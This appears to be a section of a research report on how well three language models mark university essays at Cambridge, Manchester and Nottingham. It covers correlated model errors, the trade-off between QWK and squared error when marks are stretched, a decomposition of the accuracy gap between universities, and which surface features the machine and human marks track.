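On 63% of the test assignments, all three models were wrong in the same direction. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on 19%. The team calculated the 19% by multiplying together the shares of assignments that each model marked too low, doing the same for those marked too high, and adding the two products.

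This is why averaging the models gained so little. The benefit of averaging depends on how closely the errors are correlated:

effective number of markers = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. For these models the correlations ranged from .90 to .93, so three models were equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × .915), or about 1.06, independent ones. Combining them should divide the typical error by the square root of 1.06, which lowers it by about 3%. Over all 608 assignments, the typical error fell from about 9.6 for a single model to 9.3 for the three combined.

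Still, averaging the three models' scores did nearly as well as the best single model at every university, so a university that used the average would not have had to know in advance which model suited it.

The shared errors may have come from the human marks rather than the models. If the official mark for an essay is ten points too high, three good markers will all seem to have marked it too low. The team tried to allow for this by statistically removing the influence of the human mark, and the models' errors still correlated at .74 to .78. But three perfect scorers would correlate at 1 on this measure, because they would all detect the same differences in quality that the official marks had missed. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester, where they agreed least with the human marks. They may have shared a bias there, or the Manchester marks may have been less reliable. Having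 a second person mark the same assignments independently would help to settle this.

Better evidence that models make the same mistakes comes from another task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had judged each item, so the reference was much more reliable than a single mark. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the best single model did at least as well as their majority vote.

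More accurate models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more closely correlated when the models are individually more accurate or come from the same developer.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to essay marking, since its models score texts against rubrics. In most of its tests, errors were correlated even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. It lists several possible causes, including similar training, an overly literal reading of the rubric and a reluctance to give top scores, but its data couldn't distinguish between them.

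### Why stretching the marks is not a cure

If the machine marks are too close together, a university could spread them out until they vary as much as human marks do. This raises QWK, but it usually makes the marks less accurate.

Suppose the human marks have a standard deviation of 10 and a machine's marks correlate with them at .50. Because the evidence about each essay is so weak, the machine minimises squared error by keeping its marks near the average, with a standard deviation of only 5. QWK is then 2 × 25 ÷ (100 + 25), or .40. Doubling each machine mark's distance from the average doubles the covariance to 50 and raises QWK to 2 × 50 ÷ (100 + 100), or .50. But the average squared error rises from 75 to 100, because the part of each mark unrelated to the essay's quality also doubles.

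| Marks | Standard deviation | QWK | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the average | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cautious | 5 | .40 | 8.7 |
| Stretched | 10 | .50 | 10 |

The stretched marks rank the essays exactly as the unstretched marks did, and they are no closer to the human marks than the average mark would be. When the correlation is below .50, as at Manchester and Nottingham, stretching the marks to the full human spread gives a larger squared error than giving every essay the average mark.

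Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, proved a general version of this for marks from a linear formula. The marks with the highest QWK are those with the smallest squared error, stretched until they vary as much as the human marks. An engine built to maximise QWK will therefore give more extreme marks than one built to minimise error, even if both use the same information about the essays.

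Corsi and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. Adding 3.9 points to every Claude mark raised Claude's QWK from .39 to .46 and cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Widening the spread of the marks as well raised QWK to .49, but increased the average error to 7.6.

Some bunching of machine marks is therefore expected. Squared error is smallest when their standard deviation equals the human standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of marks. At Cambridge, the combined marks had about 47% of the human standard deviation and a correlation of .68 with the human marks, so they were too bunched and a moderate stretch would have helped. At Manchester (about 52% and .39) and Nottingham (70% and .48), the marks were already more spread out than their accuracy justified.

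The bunched marks are still unacceptable. An unsure forecaster should guess near the average, but a student who wrote a first-class essay needs a mark that reflects it. The only real remedy is a scorer that ranks the essays better.

### Why Manchester was harder than Cambridge

The combined mark was wrong by 8.3 points on average at Manchester and by 5.2 at Cambridge. One possible reason is that Manchester gave more marks at the ends of the scale, where the models did worst. To see how much this mattered, the team used a method from population research, the Kitagawa decomposition. It divides the assignments into four bands (below 50, the 50s, the 60s, and 70 or more) and splits the gap into two parts:

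- Grade mix: for each band, the difference between the two universities' shares of assignments × their average error in that band
- Accuracy: for each band, the difference between their errors × their average share

Cambridge had 53% of its assignments in the 60s grade band, with an average error of 2.4, while Manchester had 36%, with an average error of 5.4. In this band, grade mix contributes (.36 − .53) × 3.9, or −0.7, and accuracy contributes 3.0 × .445, or +1.3. Across all four bands, grade mix contributes 0.4 points and accuracy 2.7. Grade mix therefore accounts for only 12% of the gap, and lower accuracy within the bands accounts for 88%.

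Nottingham's average error was almost the same as Cambridge's only because two differences nearly cancelled out. Its grade mix suited the models better, which lowered the error by 0.7 points, but less accurate marking within the bands raised it by 0.8.

Lower accuracy within a band could come from errors in the official marks. If Manchester's marks contained more random error, its 60s band would include more essays that belonged in other bands, and a good scorer would seem to get them wrong. The kind of writing may matter too. At Manchester the combined mark was 6.0 points too low on research reports and 1.4 too low on coursework essays. But the size of the errors, ignoring their direction, didn't differ reliably between kinds of assignment at either Manchester or Nottingham. Cambridge had only exam essays, so the study can't separate the effect of the university from the effect of the text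 type there.

### What the marks respond to

The team measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, vocabulary, sentence structure, linking words and language errors. Human marks were reliably related to five of them: the use of rarer words, two measures of readability, grammar errors and spelling errors. The combined machine mark was related to 20, always in the same direction as the human marks. The machine mark was more strongly related than the human marks to 28 of the 33 features.

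Because many of the features overlap, the team also combined them into six broader measures and used those to predict the marks. Together with the university, these measures explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks (32% to 37% for individual models) but only 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Some of this comes from average differences between universities, which the models' instructions had partly revealed by stating how many Firsts each university awards.

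Random error in the human marks may explain some of the gap, as with essay length in the Hewlett data. Correcting for a reliability of .70 raises the 11.1% to 16%, and correcting for .47 raises it to 24%, which is still below every model's figure. Closing the gap would require a reliability below about .35, which is possible only if the marking was as poor as in Laming's worse year.

Machine marks therefore probably follow the surface of the writing more closely than human marks do, at least when the three universities are taken together. Machine marks were more strongly related than human marks to 29 features at Manchester and 27 at Cambridge, but to only 14 at Nottingham.

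Length and density of information were the strongest predictors of both human and machine marks. Sentence complexity predicted the machine marks but had no detectable effect on the human ones, and Corsi and colleagues treat this as the main difference in kind. The evidence for it is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated effect on human marks was 0.01 of a mark but the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.3 to +0.3, and the top of that range is close to the machine estimate of 0.34. However, the machine marks are less spread out, so 0.34 of a mark is a larger effect relative to their spread.

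This is some evidence of construct under-representation, but not proof. The criteria at all three universities cover command of sources, argument and critical analysis, as well as style and presentation. A model that rewarded style and ignored argument would produce results like these, but so would one that judged argument well, if students who argue well also write longer assignments with a richer vocabulary. The measured features left more than 60% of the variation in the machine marks unexplained, and part of that might be a response to argument. They also left nearly 90% of the variation in the human marks unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that was expert judgement rather than inconsistency.

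Researchers could tell these explanations apart by altering some of the assignments and having people and models mark them again, as in the tests for padding. Corsi and colleagues warn that rewarding surface features could disadvantage students because of their language background or schooling, but they didn't compare groups of students.

### Models with no marked examples

The team gave the models no marked examples because that is how staff currently use chatbots. The results may not apply to a model that a university has trained on its own marks, but few universities could do this for each task. Texas refitted its engine on thousands of human-marked essays for a single writing task, whereas the 761 assignments in this study answered 87 different tasks, or about nine each.

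Giving a model examples takes less data, but the study by Kay and colleagues suggests it may not help much. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university, and in some tests gave the models human marks, with or without the markers' written feedback. Agreement improved on a few criteria, but the gains were modest and inconsistent, and the models' marks stayed bunched together. The models gave about 16 points more than the human marker to an essay the human had marked at 50, and about 13 fewer to one marked at 80. Kay and colleagues had only one human mark per essay and chose the essays to cover a wide range of marks, so the figures may not describe an ordinary class.

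Those models usually marked higher than people did, whereas the three models at Cambridge, Manchester and Nottingham marked lower. Differences like this support Corsi and colleagues' advice that a university should test a model on its own assignments and test it again after every update. But their claim that evidence from elsewhere "licenses nothing locally" goes too far. The bunching appeared at all three universities and in the bioscience essays, so another university should expect it and check for it first.

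OPRAISE suggests a more limited use, in which a model marks each assignment alongside a person and a large difference triggers a review. The bunching would cause trouble here too. The combined mark for a First was almost 12 points too low on average, so reviewing every difference of ten points or more would probably send back a large share of the Firsts, whether or not the human marker had made a mistake. Comparing how the person and the model rank each assignment in the class would avoid most of this problem.
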